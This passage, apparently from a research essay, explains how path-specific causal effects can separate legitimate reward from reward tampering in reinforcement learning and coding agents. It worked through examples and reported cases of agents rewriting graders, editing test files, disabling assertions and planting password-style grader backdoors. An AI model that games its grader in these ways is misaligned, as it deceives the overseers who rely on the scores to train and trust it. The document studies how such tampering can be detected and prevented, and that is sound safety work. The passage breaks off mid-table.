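# Path-specific causal effects as a test for illegitimate influence on reward

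## Rewards, tampering and causal diagrams

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by scoring its actions with a number, called the reward, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent can raise its reward by doing the task its designers intended. If its actions can affect the system that computes the reward, it can also raise the reward by interfering with that system or its inputs. Researchers call this reward tampering.

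One proposal for telling the two apart is to examine the causal paths by which an action affects the reward. It uses path-specific effects, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined in 2001. A path-specific effect is the part of an action's effect that travels only along chosen causal paths. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposed training agents to maximise only the effect on reward that bypasses certain sensitive parts of the world, such as the physical implementation of the reward function.

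### What training on a reward does

Coding agents are the clearest current case. An agent of this kind is a language model that reads and edits the files of a software project, runs commands and leaves behind a repaired program. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, describe a working training system. Each task consists of a problem statement, a code repository and a verifier, which is a program that runs tests on the repository once the agent has finished. The verifier returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that maximise the expected reward,

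$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau)],$$

where $x$ is a task and $\tau$ is the record of one attempt at it. In practice the agent makes a whole group of attempts at the same task, and the trainer gives attempt $i$ an "advantage",

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\mathrm{std}(r) + \delta},$$

which is the attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. (The tiny constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero.) The update then makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less so. When every attempt in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

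Neither formula has a term for how an attempt obtained its reward. A reward of 1 carries the same weight in the parameter update whether the attempt made a correct repair or disabled a test. Du and colleagues therefore call the learning signal "only as trustworthy as the sandbox and the verifier".

Researchers dispute whether an agent trained this way comes to want reward for its own sake. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that it mostly would not, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. On this account, an agent rewarded for putting trash in a can acquires trash-finding habits but has no particular reason to press the button that dispenses the reward. Turner accepts that an agent that happened to press the button early in training would become more likely to press it again, and advises keeping the button away from the agent until it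 can model the effects of pressing it.

That advice is hard to follow with coding agents. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) points out that test fixtures, equality comparators and evaluation hooks sit in the same repository as the files the agent has to edit. Before Du and colleagues added defences, they measured agents editing test files at rates between 2.4% and 19.4%. If such an edit raises the reward, training reinforces it like any other action. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) makes the more general point that an agent that cares only about passing correct tests gets less reward than one that also passes the erroneous tests, so wherever the reward is flawed, training favours another motive over the one the developer intended. This section can therefore leave open what agents want, since on either view the score determines which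 behaviour training reinforces.

### Two kinds of tampering

Most later work uses the distinction between observed and intended reward from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021). The observed reward is the output of the "reward process", which consists of an implemented reward function (typically a computer program), the mechanism that collects data for it, and sometimes a channel through which a user can update it. The intended reward is the one that would encourage the task the designer had in mind. At time $t$, the observed reward is $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ and the intended reward is $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$, where $S_t$ is the state of the world, $\Theta_t$ is the reward function's settings at that time, and $\Theta_*$ is the settings the designer meant. Textbook reinforcement learning has a single fixed reward function, but here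 $\Theta_t$ has a time index because the agent's actions may change it.

Reward function tampering means changing the reward function in ways the designer did not allow for. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. The designer wants diamonds. One setting determines what a diamond is worth and another what a rock is worth. Each is either +1 or −1, and the agent can flip it by stepping on its tile. At the start, the settings wrongly favour rocks. The designer expects the agent to visit another tile, called the user, which corrects them. An agent that maximises observed reward instead makes both settings +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds.

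The other kind, input tampering, corrupts the reward function's inputs but leaves the function itself unchanged. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. In a second version of the grid, the agent and the reward function see only four nearby tiles, and the agent can add fake diamonds to this view. It gets the most reward by covering the whole view with them and walking to the goal area. Because the agent relies on the same view, the fakes may hide information it needs, which discourages tampering. This deterrent disappears if the reward function has its own sensors.

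Both kinds of tampering occur in software. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites studies of agents that disabled assertions (the lines in a test that check a result) and of agents that falsified intermediate metrics. Disabling an assertion changes the reward function, while falsifying a metric changes its input. When agents rewrite their own tools, later versions inherit the altered parts, so the damage can accumulate.

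Much undeserved reward involves no tampering. Du and colleagues found that agents read the project's version history, which sometimes contained the finished repair, at rates of 4.6% to 20.5%. This is a shortcut, but the grader still evaluates the code it receives as intended. They also found a fault, with an incidence of 2.5%, in which the grader applied the reference solution, so the reward was high whatever the agent had done. Everitt and colleagues likewise distinguish tampering from "gaming", in which a badly written reward function rewards the wrong states and the agent visits them.

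Their definitions depend on the word "inappropriate", as they acknowledge. An agent tampers with the reward function when it breaks one of the conditions under which the user expected the implemented function to match the intended one. It tampers with the input when it changes the relation between the world and the data beyond the intended range; turning a camera to look at something else is normally within that range. A list of states, actions and rewards is not enough to determine whether tampering has occurred, because someone must also specify which part of the world is the reward function and which changes to it are acceptable. The causal methods built on this work therefore also depend on the designer's judgement.

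Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event when it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. A change to the reward process can easily meet both conditions, but if the reward function already gives the maximum in every state, the agent has nothing to gain. In 2021 they judged that agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. By 2026 edits to test files had become an ordinary engineering nuisance, which Du and colleagues handle by withholding the tests until grading and undoing any changes to the test files. Such barriers work against the exploits their builders know about. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation to keep up with agents' abilities indefinitely, so they look for ways to design agents that gain nothing from tampering. Such designs require a way to identify which part of a reward was caused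 by tampering.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, with no loops. Whether an effect is direct depends on which variables are in the graph. If a modeller adds an intermediate step, a direct cause becomes an indirect one. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than including one. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) explain in *Causal Inference* that a missing arrow means there is no direct effect, whereas an arrow means only that one is possible.

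A structural causal model adds the quantities. It gives every variable an equation, with the variable's direct causes and an independent noise term as inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has a homely example without noise, a gas grill on which

- gas level = gas connected × knob setting
- flame = gas level × igniter
- meat cooked = flame × meat on the grill.

With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is 3 (high) and the meat comes out at 3 (well done). Now suppose someone sets the flame to 1 regardless of the gas level. In the model this is the do-operation, written do(flame = 1), which replaces the flame's equation with "flame = 1" and keeps all the other equations. The meat comes out rare. The gas level stays at 3, because an intervention has effects only in the direction of the arrows.

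The potential response of a variable $Y$, written $Y_x$, is the value it takes under do($X = x$). The meat is actually "well done", but its potential response to a low flame is "rare". The arrows alone are not enough to work this out, because they show which variables depend on which, but not how.

All this assumes that one can replace a single equation without disturbing the rest. Wang and colleagues warn that real systems may violate this assumption, for instance when a treatment also alters how the outcome is measured. Reward tampering is this kind of problem, because the agent's action changes the measuring device. The remedy is to represent the device as a separate variable, like the settings $\Theta_t$ in the rocks-and-diamonds grid, so that the equation for reward can stay fixed while the device changes.

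A causal influence diagram is a causal graph in which some nodes are an agent's decisions, others are its utility (here, its reward), and the rest describe the world. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal version in which every node except the decision has an equation. The agent supplies the decision's equation by choosing a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into an action. Once the policy is fixed, the model is an ordinary structural causal model, so the do-operation and potential responses apply as before.

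In the diagram for the rocks-and-diamonds grid, two paths lead from the first action $A_1$ to the next reward $R_2$. The designer wants the agent to use the path through the state of the world, $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$. The other path goes through the settings of the reward function, $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$, and makes tampering a possible means to reward. In the terminology of these diagrams, it allows an instrumental control incentive over the settings. An arrow permits an effect without guaranteeing one, so the graph alone can rule out such an incentive but can't establish that it exists.

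### A coding agent with four options

A smaller case of the same shape is enough to work through the arithmetic. A coding agent takes one action, $A$. The action affects two things. $S$ is the number of tests, out of ten, that the agent's code passes on the intact grader. $Z$ is the grader program itself, which is either intact or altered. The reward $R$ is the score the grader reports:

$$R = S \text{ if } Z \text{ is intact}, \qquad R = 10 \text{ if } Z \text{ is altered}.$$

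The notation follows Farquhar and colleagues. $S$ is the robust part of the world, and $Z$ is the "delicate" part, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. The agent has four options, and for simplicity all outcomes are deterministic.

| Action | $S$: tests passed on the intact grader | $Z$: grader | $R$: score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | intact | 2 |
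| Fix the code | 7 | intact | 7 |
| Rewrite the grader | 2 | altered | 10 |
| Edit a shared library | 8 | altered, by accident | 10 |

The last action, editing the library, is the awkward case. It leaves the code in better shape than the direct fix does, but it also happens to break the grader, which then reports 10 regardless of the code's quality.

The graph has two paths from action to reward, $A \to S \to R$ and $A \to Z \to R$. No arrow joins $S$ and $Z$, because the quality of the code and the grader do not affect each other. No arrow runs directly from $A$ to $R$, because the action can change the score only through the code or the grader. The last column of the table lists the potential responses of $R$ to the four actions. Intervening on the grader alone, do($Z$ = altered), would give a score of 10 under all four.

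Suppose an agent in training tries each action once, and the trainer applies the advantage formula to the four scores. Their average is 7.25. The honest fix scores 7, just below the average, so training makes it slightly less likely. Rewriting the grader and editing the library get the same positive advantage, so training encourages them equally.

Compared with doing nothing, the fix gains 5 points, all through the code. The rewrite gains 8, all through the grader, since the code still passes only two tests. The library edit also gains 8, but it changes both the code and the grader, and the total does not show how to divide the gain between them. The problem is to decide which part of each gain should count.

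## How an effect is split by causal path

Medical researchers have long had to divide effects in this way. In an example that Hesslow published in the 1970s, birth-control pills raise the risk of thrombosis (a blood clot) by putting a chemical in the blood, but they also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. A study that only compares women on the pill with women off it measures the two effects combined, and they could nearly cancel. Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* roughly defines the effect along a path as the amount by which a change in the cause would change the outcome if only that path transmitted it. In reality all the paths transmit at once, so the definition needs an exact meaning for "only that path".

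### Total, controlled and natural effects

Take a treatment $X$, an outcome $Y$, and a mediator $M$, which is a variable on a causal path between them that carries part of the effect. $X$ affects $Y$ directly and also through $M$. Let $x$ be the new treatment and $x^*$ the reference treatment, for instance no treatment at all. The total effect is

$$TE = \mathbb{E}[Y_x] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the noise terms, which here means over patients. A randomised trial of the treatment measures this quantity. The mediator responds to the treatment as it normally would.

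The running example in Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) is a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and aspirin may change how well the drug works. An experimenter could prescribe the same aspirin dose $m$ to everyone and then compare the drug with no drug. That comparison gives the controlled direct effect,

$$CDE(m) = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x,m}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*,m}].$$

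There is one such effect for every dose, and they can differ.

Now suppose the manufacturer finds a way to remove the headaches and wants to know how well the drug would still work. No single dose gives the answer, because people take aspirin for other reasons too, and in different amounts. The right comparison gives each patient the drug but keeps that patient's aspirin at the level he or she would have taken without it. Pearl calls the result the natural direct effect:

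$$NDE = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x,\,M_{x^*}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}].$$

The natural indirect effect swaps the roles. It withholds the drug but gives each patient the aspirin that he or she would have taken on the drug:

$$NIE = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*,\,M_x}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}].$$

The indirect effect has no controlled version. An experimenter can block the indirect path by fixing the aspirin dose, but can't block the direct path this way because it contains no variable to fix.

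Robins and Greenland (1992) studied the natural direct effect under the name "pure" direct effect in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*. Pearl adopted their definition and renamed it, according to Robins and Richardson (2010) in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*. He then extended the idea from direct and indirect effects to any set of paths.

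Pearl also applies the formulas to hiring. An applicant's sex may affect hiring directly, which is illegitimate, or through qualifications. Courts in discrimination cases look only at the direct path. With men as the reference group, the natural direct effect is the change in men's hiring if employers treated them as if they were women. The natural indirect effect is the change if men instead had women's qualifications.

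### Nested counterfactuals

The expression $Y_{x,\,M_{x^*}}$ has one potential response inside another. For a patient, it is the outcome if they were given the drug but their aspirin intake were set to what it would have been without treatment. This is a nested counterfactual, the value a variable would take if one of its causes were set to what that cause would have been under a different action. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes such quantities as a pair of hypothetical interventions that may be incompatible, since they set the same treatment to $x$ for some paths and to $x^*$ for others.

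An ordinary intervention can't represent the manufacturer's improvement. Under do($M = m$) every patient gets the same $m$, but $M_{x^*}$ varies from patient to patient. Adding "headache" to the model and setting it to zero doesn't work either, because that would also remove headaches with other causes. The improvement removes only the arrow from drug to headache.

The controlled and natural direct effects can differ even for a single patient. Suppose a man takes aspirin when he takes the drug and not otherwise, and recovers if and only if he takes both. If recovery counts as 1 and non-recovery as 0, the total effect of the drug is 1, and so is the controlled direct effect with aspirin fixed at "yes". The natural direct effect is 0, because without the drug he takes no aspirin, and without aspirin the drug does nothing for him.

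Nobody can observe a patient both treated and untreated at the same time, and Robins and Greenland showed that randomising the treatment alone does not separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Sometimes, however, the treatment can be split into components. In *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways*, Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser (2018) give the example of smoking, which exposes people to both smoke and nicotine, whereas a nicotine patch delivers the nicotine without the smoke.

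The parts of a software system are often easier to separate than the components of a cigarette. If a trainer runs the agent's code against a clean copy of the grader, the resulting score is a nested counterfactual, because it is based on the code as the agent left it and the grader as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Du and colleagues do something similar when they undo an agent's changes to the test files before grading.

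### Pearl's definition for any set of paths

With several mediators, the path of interest may share variables with paths that should transmit no effect. Holding a shared variable constant would block every path through it, including the path of interest. Pearl therefore changes the inputs to each equation, so that a variable can take its new value along one arrow and keep its original value along another. The construction has four steps.

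1. Draw the causal graph and choose a subgraph $g$, which contains the edges that may carry the effect.
2. Set the action to its reference value $x^*$, work out the value of every variable, and record these values.
3. Go through the equations one by one. Wherever an input arrives along an edge outside $g$, replace it with the recorded value. Leave the inputs along edges in $g$ free to vary.
4. In this modified model, work out $Y$ under $x$ and under $x^*$, and subtract.

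In symbols, step 3 replaces the equation $f_i$ of each variable with

$$f_i^*(pa_i, u; g) = f_i\big(pa_i(g),\; pa_i^*(\bar g),\; u\big).$$

Here $pa_i(g)$ are the direct causes whose edges are in $g$, $pa_i^*(\bar g)$ are the recorded values of the other direct causes, and $u$ is the noise. The noise stays fixed, so the recorded values belong to the same patient or training run. The path-specific effect is the total effect in the modified model. Under $x^*$ the modified model gives the same outcome as the original, so the baseline for the comparison is unchanged.

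*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) illustrates the definition with AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients. In the paper's graph, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and severe headaches, for which patients take painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers each affect survival directly, while headaches affect it only through the painkillers.

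Some invented numbers make the calculation concrete. Let $A$, $P$, $B$ and $K$ stand for AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if not. Suppose a certain patient gets pneumonia and headaches if and only if he takes AZT, always treats both, and survives for

$$20 + 12A - 9P + 6B - 2K - 4AB$$

months. The last term is a harmful interaction between AZT and antibiotics. Without AZT everything is 0 and he survives 20 months. The table gives his survival when different edges into "survival" carry the effect of taking AZT.

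| Edges into survival that carry the effect | $A$ | $P$ | $B$ | $K$ | Months | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (total effect) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 23 | +3 |
| Only the edge from AZT (natural direct effect) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 | +12 |
| All except the edge from AZT (natural indirect effect) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 15 | −5 |
| All except the edge from antibiotics | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 21 | +1 |

The last row shows the effect that interests Avin and colleagues, who want to study how antibiotics and AZT interact. It is neither a direct nor an indirect effect. The patient takes AZT and gets pneumonia, but his survival is calculated as if he took no antibiotics, as would have been the case without AZT. This effect is +1 month and the total effect is +3, so antibiotics add two months to his survival on AZT. Treating the pneumonia adds six months, and the interaction takes away four.

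Given the equation, this is simple arithmetic. Avin and colleagues proved that without it, even unlimited experiments cannot determine the effect in the last row, because pneumonia is a "recanting witness", meaning that it has both a permitted and a severed path to survival.

### The coding agent again

The same procedure applies to the coding agent, with "do nothing" as the reference action. A different reference action would give different numbers. If the agent does nothing, the code passes $S = 2$ tests, the grader $Z$ is intact, and the score $R$ is 2.

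To measure the effect through the code alone, we leave the edge $A \to S$ active and hold the grader at its reference value, which is intact. The score is then the number of tests the code passes. To measure the effect through the grader alone, we hold the code at its reference value of two passing tests and let only the grader respond to the action.

| Action | Total effect | Through $S$ alone | Through $Z$ alone |
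|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the code | 7 − 2 = 5 | 7 − 2 = 5 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Rewrite the grader | 10 − 2 = 8 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Edit a shared library | 10 − 2 = 8 | 8 − 2 = 6 | 10 − 2 = 8 |

Severing the arrow into the grader gives the same result as severing the arrow out of it. Avin and colleagues show that this holds for a variable when every arrow into it or every arrow out of it is severed, and the grader in this graph has only one of each.

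The effect through the code separates the rewrite from the library edit, at 0 against 6, although their total effects are equal.

### Why the parts need not add up

For the library edit, the effects along the two paths are 6 and 8, which add up to 14, but the total effect is 8. The sum differs from the total because the two mediators interact. Once the grader is altered, it outputs 10 whatever the code does, so the improvement in the code no longer affects the score. Each path-specific effect measures how much one path would raise the score with the other switched off, and here either path alone would raise it.

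Pearl derived the relation that does hold in general. The total effect equals the effect along one path, starting from the reference, minus the effect along the other path of changing back from the new action to the reference:

$$TE(x, x^*) = NIE(x, x^*) - NDE(x^*, x).$$

The same algebra splits the gain of 8 between the code and the grader, but their shares depend on which is counted first. If the code is counted first, it adds 6. The grader accounts for the other 2, because restoring it after the library edit would lower the score from 10 to 8. If the grader is counted first, it adds all 8. The code then accounts for nothing, because restoring the old code while the grader stays altered would leave the score at 10.

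A researcher can make the effects add up to the total by choosing one of these orders. Shpitser and Sarkar (2017) do this in *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* by measuring the direct effect with the mediator already at its new value. One could also average the two orders, which assigns 3 points to the code and 5 to the grader. These are all conventions, and the causal model does not favour any of them, so no unique share of the library edit's reward is "due to" tampering. The natural effects always sum to the total only in special cases, such as linear models, where no mediator changes the influence of another.

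Interactions can also make the natural direct and indirect effects add up to less than the total effect. For the patient who recovers only with both drug and aspirin, the direct and indirect effects are both 0, yet the total effect is 1. A coding agent could produce the same pattern by altering the grader to accept any program that contains a password, and then putting the password in its code. Neither change alone would increase its reward. A zero effect through the grader alone therefore doesn't prove that the grader played no part.

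Each path-specific effect is still well defined on its own. Given the equations, the reference action and the permitted edges, the library edit's effect through the code is 6, however one describes the rest of the gain. A trainer who wants to reward only that effect does not need to divide up the total gain.

### Choosing treatments by one path

Medical statisticians had already used a path-specific effect as something to maximise. Shpitser and Sarkar took the case of HIV. Antiretroviral drugs act chemically on the disease, but they also differ in how faithfully patients take them, partly because of side effects. A rule that picks the drug with the best overall result combines the two. Shpitser and Sarkar instead looked for a rule $f$ that assigns a treatment on the basis of a patient's characteristics $W$ so as to maximise

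$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y_{f(W),\,M_{x^*}}\big],$$

where $M_{x^*}$ is the patient's adherence under a fixed reference treatment. A drug earns no credit for being easier to take than the reference drug, and loses none for being harder. Treatment often involves a series of decisions, so they worked backwards from the last one and trained a classifier to make each choice. They tested the method only on simulated patients.

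Nabi and colleagues applied the idea to records of more than 50,000 HIV patients in Nigeria, each of whom started on one of five standard drug regimens. They held adherence and signs of drug toxicity at reference levels. The outcome was the logarithm of the CD4 count, a measure of immune function for which higher is better. They used four estimation methods, two covering two treatment decisions over a year and two covering one decision over six months. The table shows their estimates of the average outcome under the best rule for the chemical path and under the best rule for the overall effect, with 95% confidence intervals.

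| Method | Decisions | Observed in the data | Best path rule | Best overall rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-formula | 2 | 5.64 | 6.89 (5.76–7.10) | 6.79 (5.68–6.90) |
| Q-learning | 2 | 5.64 | 7.34 (6.10–7.55) | 6.89 (5.82–7.12) |
| Value search | 1 | 5.54 | 5.58 (5.54–5.62) | 5.56 (5.55–5.58) |
| G-estimation | 1 | 5.54 | 5.62 (5.50–5.67) | 5.79 (5.59–6.04) |

The path rule does better under three methods and worse under G-estimation, but the intervals overlap every time. The largest figures are also hard to believe. If these are natural logarithms, the Q-learning estimate for the path rule corresponds to a typical count of about 1,500 cells per cubic millimetre, up from about 280 in the data. Nabi and colleagues give 1,500 as the top of the normal range. So the study shows that one can compute such rules from real records, but it is weak evidence that they are better for patients.

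The two columns of results also describe different conditions, because the path rule's figure assumes that every patient has the adherence and toxicity that the reference treatment would have produced. In practice, patients on a harsher drug would still suffer its side effects and skip doses, and no rule can then beat the one that truly maximises the overall effect. Nabi and colleagues suggest that the path rule can look better because some chemically stronger drugs are harder to take, and the path rule's objective leaves out that drawback. Shpitser and Sarkar therefore recommend such rules for settings where someone can control adherence.

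The choice of path changes the treatment. In the value search, Nabi and colleagues divided the five regimens into two groups and looked for the best CD4 count at which to switch between them. This cutoff was 550 for the chemical path and 250 for the overall effect, so patients with counts in between would get different drugs under the two objectives.

The objective that Farquhar and colleagues proposed for AI agents has the same form, with the agent's policy in place of the treatment rule and a delicate part of the world, such as the grader, in place of adherence. The reasons for ignoring the mediator differ, however. A doctor would welcome any improvement that came through better adherence, so a rule that ignores that improvement may leave patients less healthy than they could be, whereas the extra points from an altered grader are worth nothing to the designer of a coding agent.

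## Tampering defined by the path that influence takes

A designer can use path-specific effects to test for tampering by drawing the causal graph, choosing a reference action and marking the paths through which an action is permitted to affect the reward. An action tampers to the extent that it changes the reward through other paths. In the coding example, the designer permits the path through the code, $A \to S \to R$, but not the path through the grader, $A \to Z \to R$, so rewriting the grader is tampering and fixing the code is not.

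Farquhar and colleagues proposed this as a training objective, not a definition of reward tampering, which is one of several problems they apply it to. A definition has to classify every action correctly, whereas a training objective can lead to good behaviour even if it misjudges some actions that the agent would never take.

The phrase "to the extent" also needs an exact meaning, since the effects along separate paths need not add up to the total. With $a^*$ as the reference action, there are two natural measures:

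$$R_{a^*,\,Z_a} - R_{a^*} \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_a - R_{a,\,Z_{a^*}}.$$

The first is the gain in score from altering the grader while keeping the old code. The second is the drop in score from restoring the grader while keeping the new code. For the library edit, the first is 8 and the second is 2.

Each measure misses some tampering. The first is 0 for the agent that makes the grader accept a password and puts the password in its code. The second is 0 for an agent that rewrites the grader but also writes perfect code, because restoring the grader would not lower its reward. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found a run of this second kind in *EvilGenie*, a benchmark that gives coding agents easy opportunities to cheat. Google's Gemini agent edited the test script before its last test run, but its solution was also correct under the original script. They still classed the run as cheating.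 To catch all these cases, a designer can treat an action as tampering when either measure is above zero.

Under the older definition from Everitt and colleagues, an agent tampers when it breaks a condition that the user relied on, whether or not the reward changes. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, flipping the reward settings is tampering, but letting the user correct them is not. Both actions affect the reward through the settings, so the path criterion treats them alike unless the designer adds a node for the user's correction and permits the path through it.

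### A path, an effect and an incentive

Three claims about tampering are easy to confuse. The first is that the graph contains an unintended path from action to reward. This claim is about the set-up, so it holds whatever the agent does. An engineer who finds that an agent has permission to write to its own test files has established only this first claim.

The claim that a particular action has an effect along that path is separate from the claim that the path exists. The honest fix leaves the grader intact, so it has no effect along that path.

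The last claim is that the agent has an incentive to use the path. This concerns the agent's whole decision problem, and researchers have given it a formal definition. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R_{X_a} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R \mid o]$$

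for some alternative action $a$, where $o$ is what the agent observes before acting. The right-hand side is the reward the agent expects from its best policy. The left-hand side is a nested counterfactual, in which $X$ takes the value it would have had under action $a$ while everything else responds to the best policy as usual. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in a blog post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, explain the idea by giving the agent two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through $X$, and the other affects it in all other ways. If the first copy makes a difference to the reward, the agent has an incentive to control $X$.

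In the coding example, an agent that maximises its score has two best actions, rewriting the grader and editing the library, which score 10 each. The test for an incentive over the grader is to recompute these scores with the grader in the state it would have had if the agent had done nothing. The rewrite then scores 2 and the library edit scores 8. Every optimal policy scores lower, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive over the grader.

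The same test gives the opposite result for the code. Under both of the best actions, the grader gives a score of 10 to any code, so swapping in the code from a different action never changes the score. The agent therefore has no incentive to control the quality of its code, which is the one thing the designer wanted it to work on.

Computing all this requires the equations, but a quicker test uses only the graph. Everitt and colleagues proved that a causal influence diagram admits an instrumental control incentive over $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through $X$ to the reward. The path is necessary because the agent's choice cannot change $X$ if no path leads from the decision to $X$, and changing $X$ cannot change the reward if no path leads from $X$ to the reward. Conversely, they show that for any graph with such a path, one can write equations that produce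 the incentive. Admitting an incentive is therefore weaker than having one. The coding graph admits an incentive over the code, since $A \to S \to R$ is a directed path, but with the example's equations the agent doesn't have one.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) illustrates the graph test with a lecturer who must decide whether to put a lecture online and who cares about students' test results. Attendance lies on a path from the decision to the results, so the lecturer may have an incentive to influence it. Illness among the students also affects attendance. The lecturer would like to control illness too, but can't, and so has no instrumental control incentive over it. The test also excludes pure side effects. An agent has no incentive to control a variable that has no path to the reward, even if the best action always changes that variable a lot.

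Carey and colleagues also note that the condition is equivalent to a nonzero natural indirect effect through the variable under every optimal policy. The claim about incentives is therefore the same claim about effects, with the agent's best action as the reference instead of "do nothing".

The graph test shows only whether an incentive exists. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it can't compare the strengths of incentives, so it doesn't distinguish a grader that offers one extra point from one that offers a million. It also assumes a single decision. To apply it to an agent that acts many times, one must either treat the agent's whole policy as one choice or fix its later behaviour in advance. The test can miss incentives in systems with several learning parts. In an "actor-critic" system, for example, one component chooses actions to get high scores from a second component, which learns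 to predict the reward. Everitt, Fox and colleagues note that the first component behaves as if it had an incentive to control the world, although it does not meet the single-decision definition.

### When an agent means to tamper

An incentive belongs to a situation, whereas people who accuse someone of tampering usually mean that they did it on purpose. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, offer a definition of purpose that uses the same causal machinery. Suppose an agent does $a$. To find out whether it intended to affect $Z$, hold $Z$ at the value that $a$ gives it, whatever the agent does, and ask whether some alternative would now be at least as good:

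$$\mathbb{E}[u(a)] \le \max_{a' \in \mathrm{REF}(a)} \mathbb{E}\big[u(a',\, Z \leftarrow Z_a)\big].$$

Here $u$ is the agent's utility, the expectation uses the agent's own beliefs, and $\mathrm{REF}(a)$ is a set of alternatives, often just "do nothing". If the inequality holds, the agent had no further reason to do $a$ once $Z$ was settled, so affecting $Z$ was its reason. (For agents with several reasons, $Z$ may be part of a larger set of variables, but the set must be the smallest one that works.)

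In one example, Louis plants a bomb at a lunch table to kill his cousin Rufus and get an inheritance. Sibella is also at the table. Louis would not plant the bomb if Rufus were certain to die anyway, but he would still plant it if Sibella were. He therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella, even if he knows that she will die.

If the alternative in the coding example is to do nothing, an agent that rewrites the grader intended to alter it, because doing nothing would also score 10 if the grader were going to be altered anyway.

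Whether the agent intended to break the grader with the library edit depends on what it believes. If it knows that the edit will break the grader, it expects a score of 10. If the grader were sure to break anyway, doing nothing would score just as well, so the agent intended the breakage. An agent that doesn't know the grader can change expects the edit to score 8. If the code were sure to pass eight tests anyway, doing nothing would also score 8, so this agent intended to improve the code, and the broken grader is a side effect. The path criterion gives the same figures in both cases because it measures what the action did to the reward. By this criterion, an agent can tamper by accident.

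The choice of variables can also change what counts as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a trolley problem in which someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting a man stops it before it reaches five others. The person who diverts it counts as intending the hit but not the death if the model has a separate variable for each, but as intending the death if a single variable covers both.

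Farquhar and colleagues take a simpler approach, which they trace to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. They assume that if an agent has an incentive to influence a delicate state and does influence it, it does so intentionally. Removing the incentive then produces an agent that does not intend to affect the state. In *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues contrast this with penalising an agent for its impact. An agent penalised in this way tries not to influence a user's preferences, and may even keep the user from developing new interests. An agent without the incentive has no reason to change or preserve those preferences.

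*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines the definition of intention and proves that it has the same graph test as the instrumental control incentive. If no directed path runs from the decision through the grader to the reward, no policy can involve an intention to alter the grader. The two concepts still differ, because intention concerns the reasons for the policy the agent chose, while the incentive concerns what every optimal policy would gain or lose.

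Ward and colleagues also derived a test of intention that relies only on behaviour, which is to guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent acts differently. When a user told the language model GPT-4 about a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, it told the user to get emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. According to the test, GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user an ambulance. An auditor could apply this test to a coding agent by rerunning it with a grader that gives full marks whatever it does. But the test is fallible. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, but more likely the extra sentence made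 the request look more dangerous.

### What makes a state delicate

The designer still has to decide which paths to sever. Farquhar and colleagues suggest severing those that pass through delicate state, by which they mean state that is subtle (hard to reward) and manipulable (easily harmed by deliberate action). They describe five sources of subtlety.

| Source | Why the designer has no usable reward | Example |
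|---|---|---|
| Not ordered | No ethical ranking of the possible states exists, or it would be wrong to write one down | A user's political views |
| Vague | A ranking exists, but nobody trusts the designers to describe it | How much outrage in a news feed is healthy |
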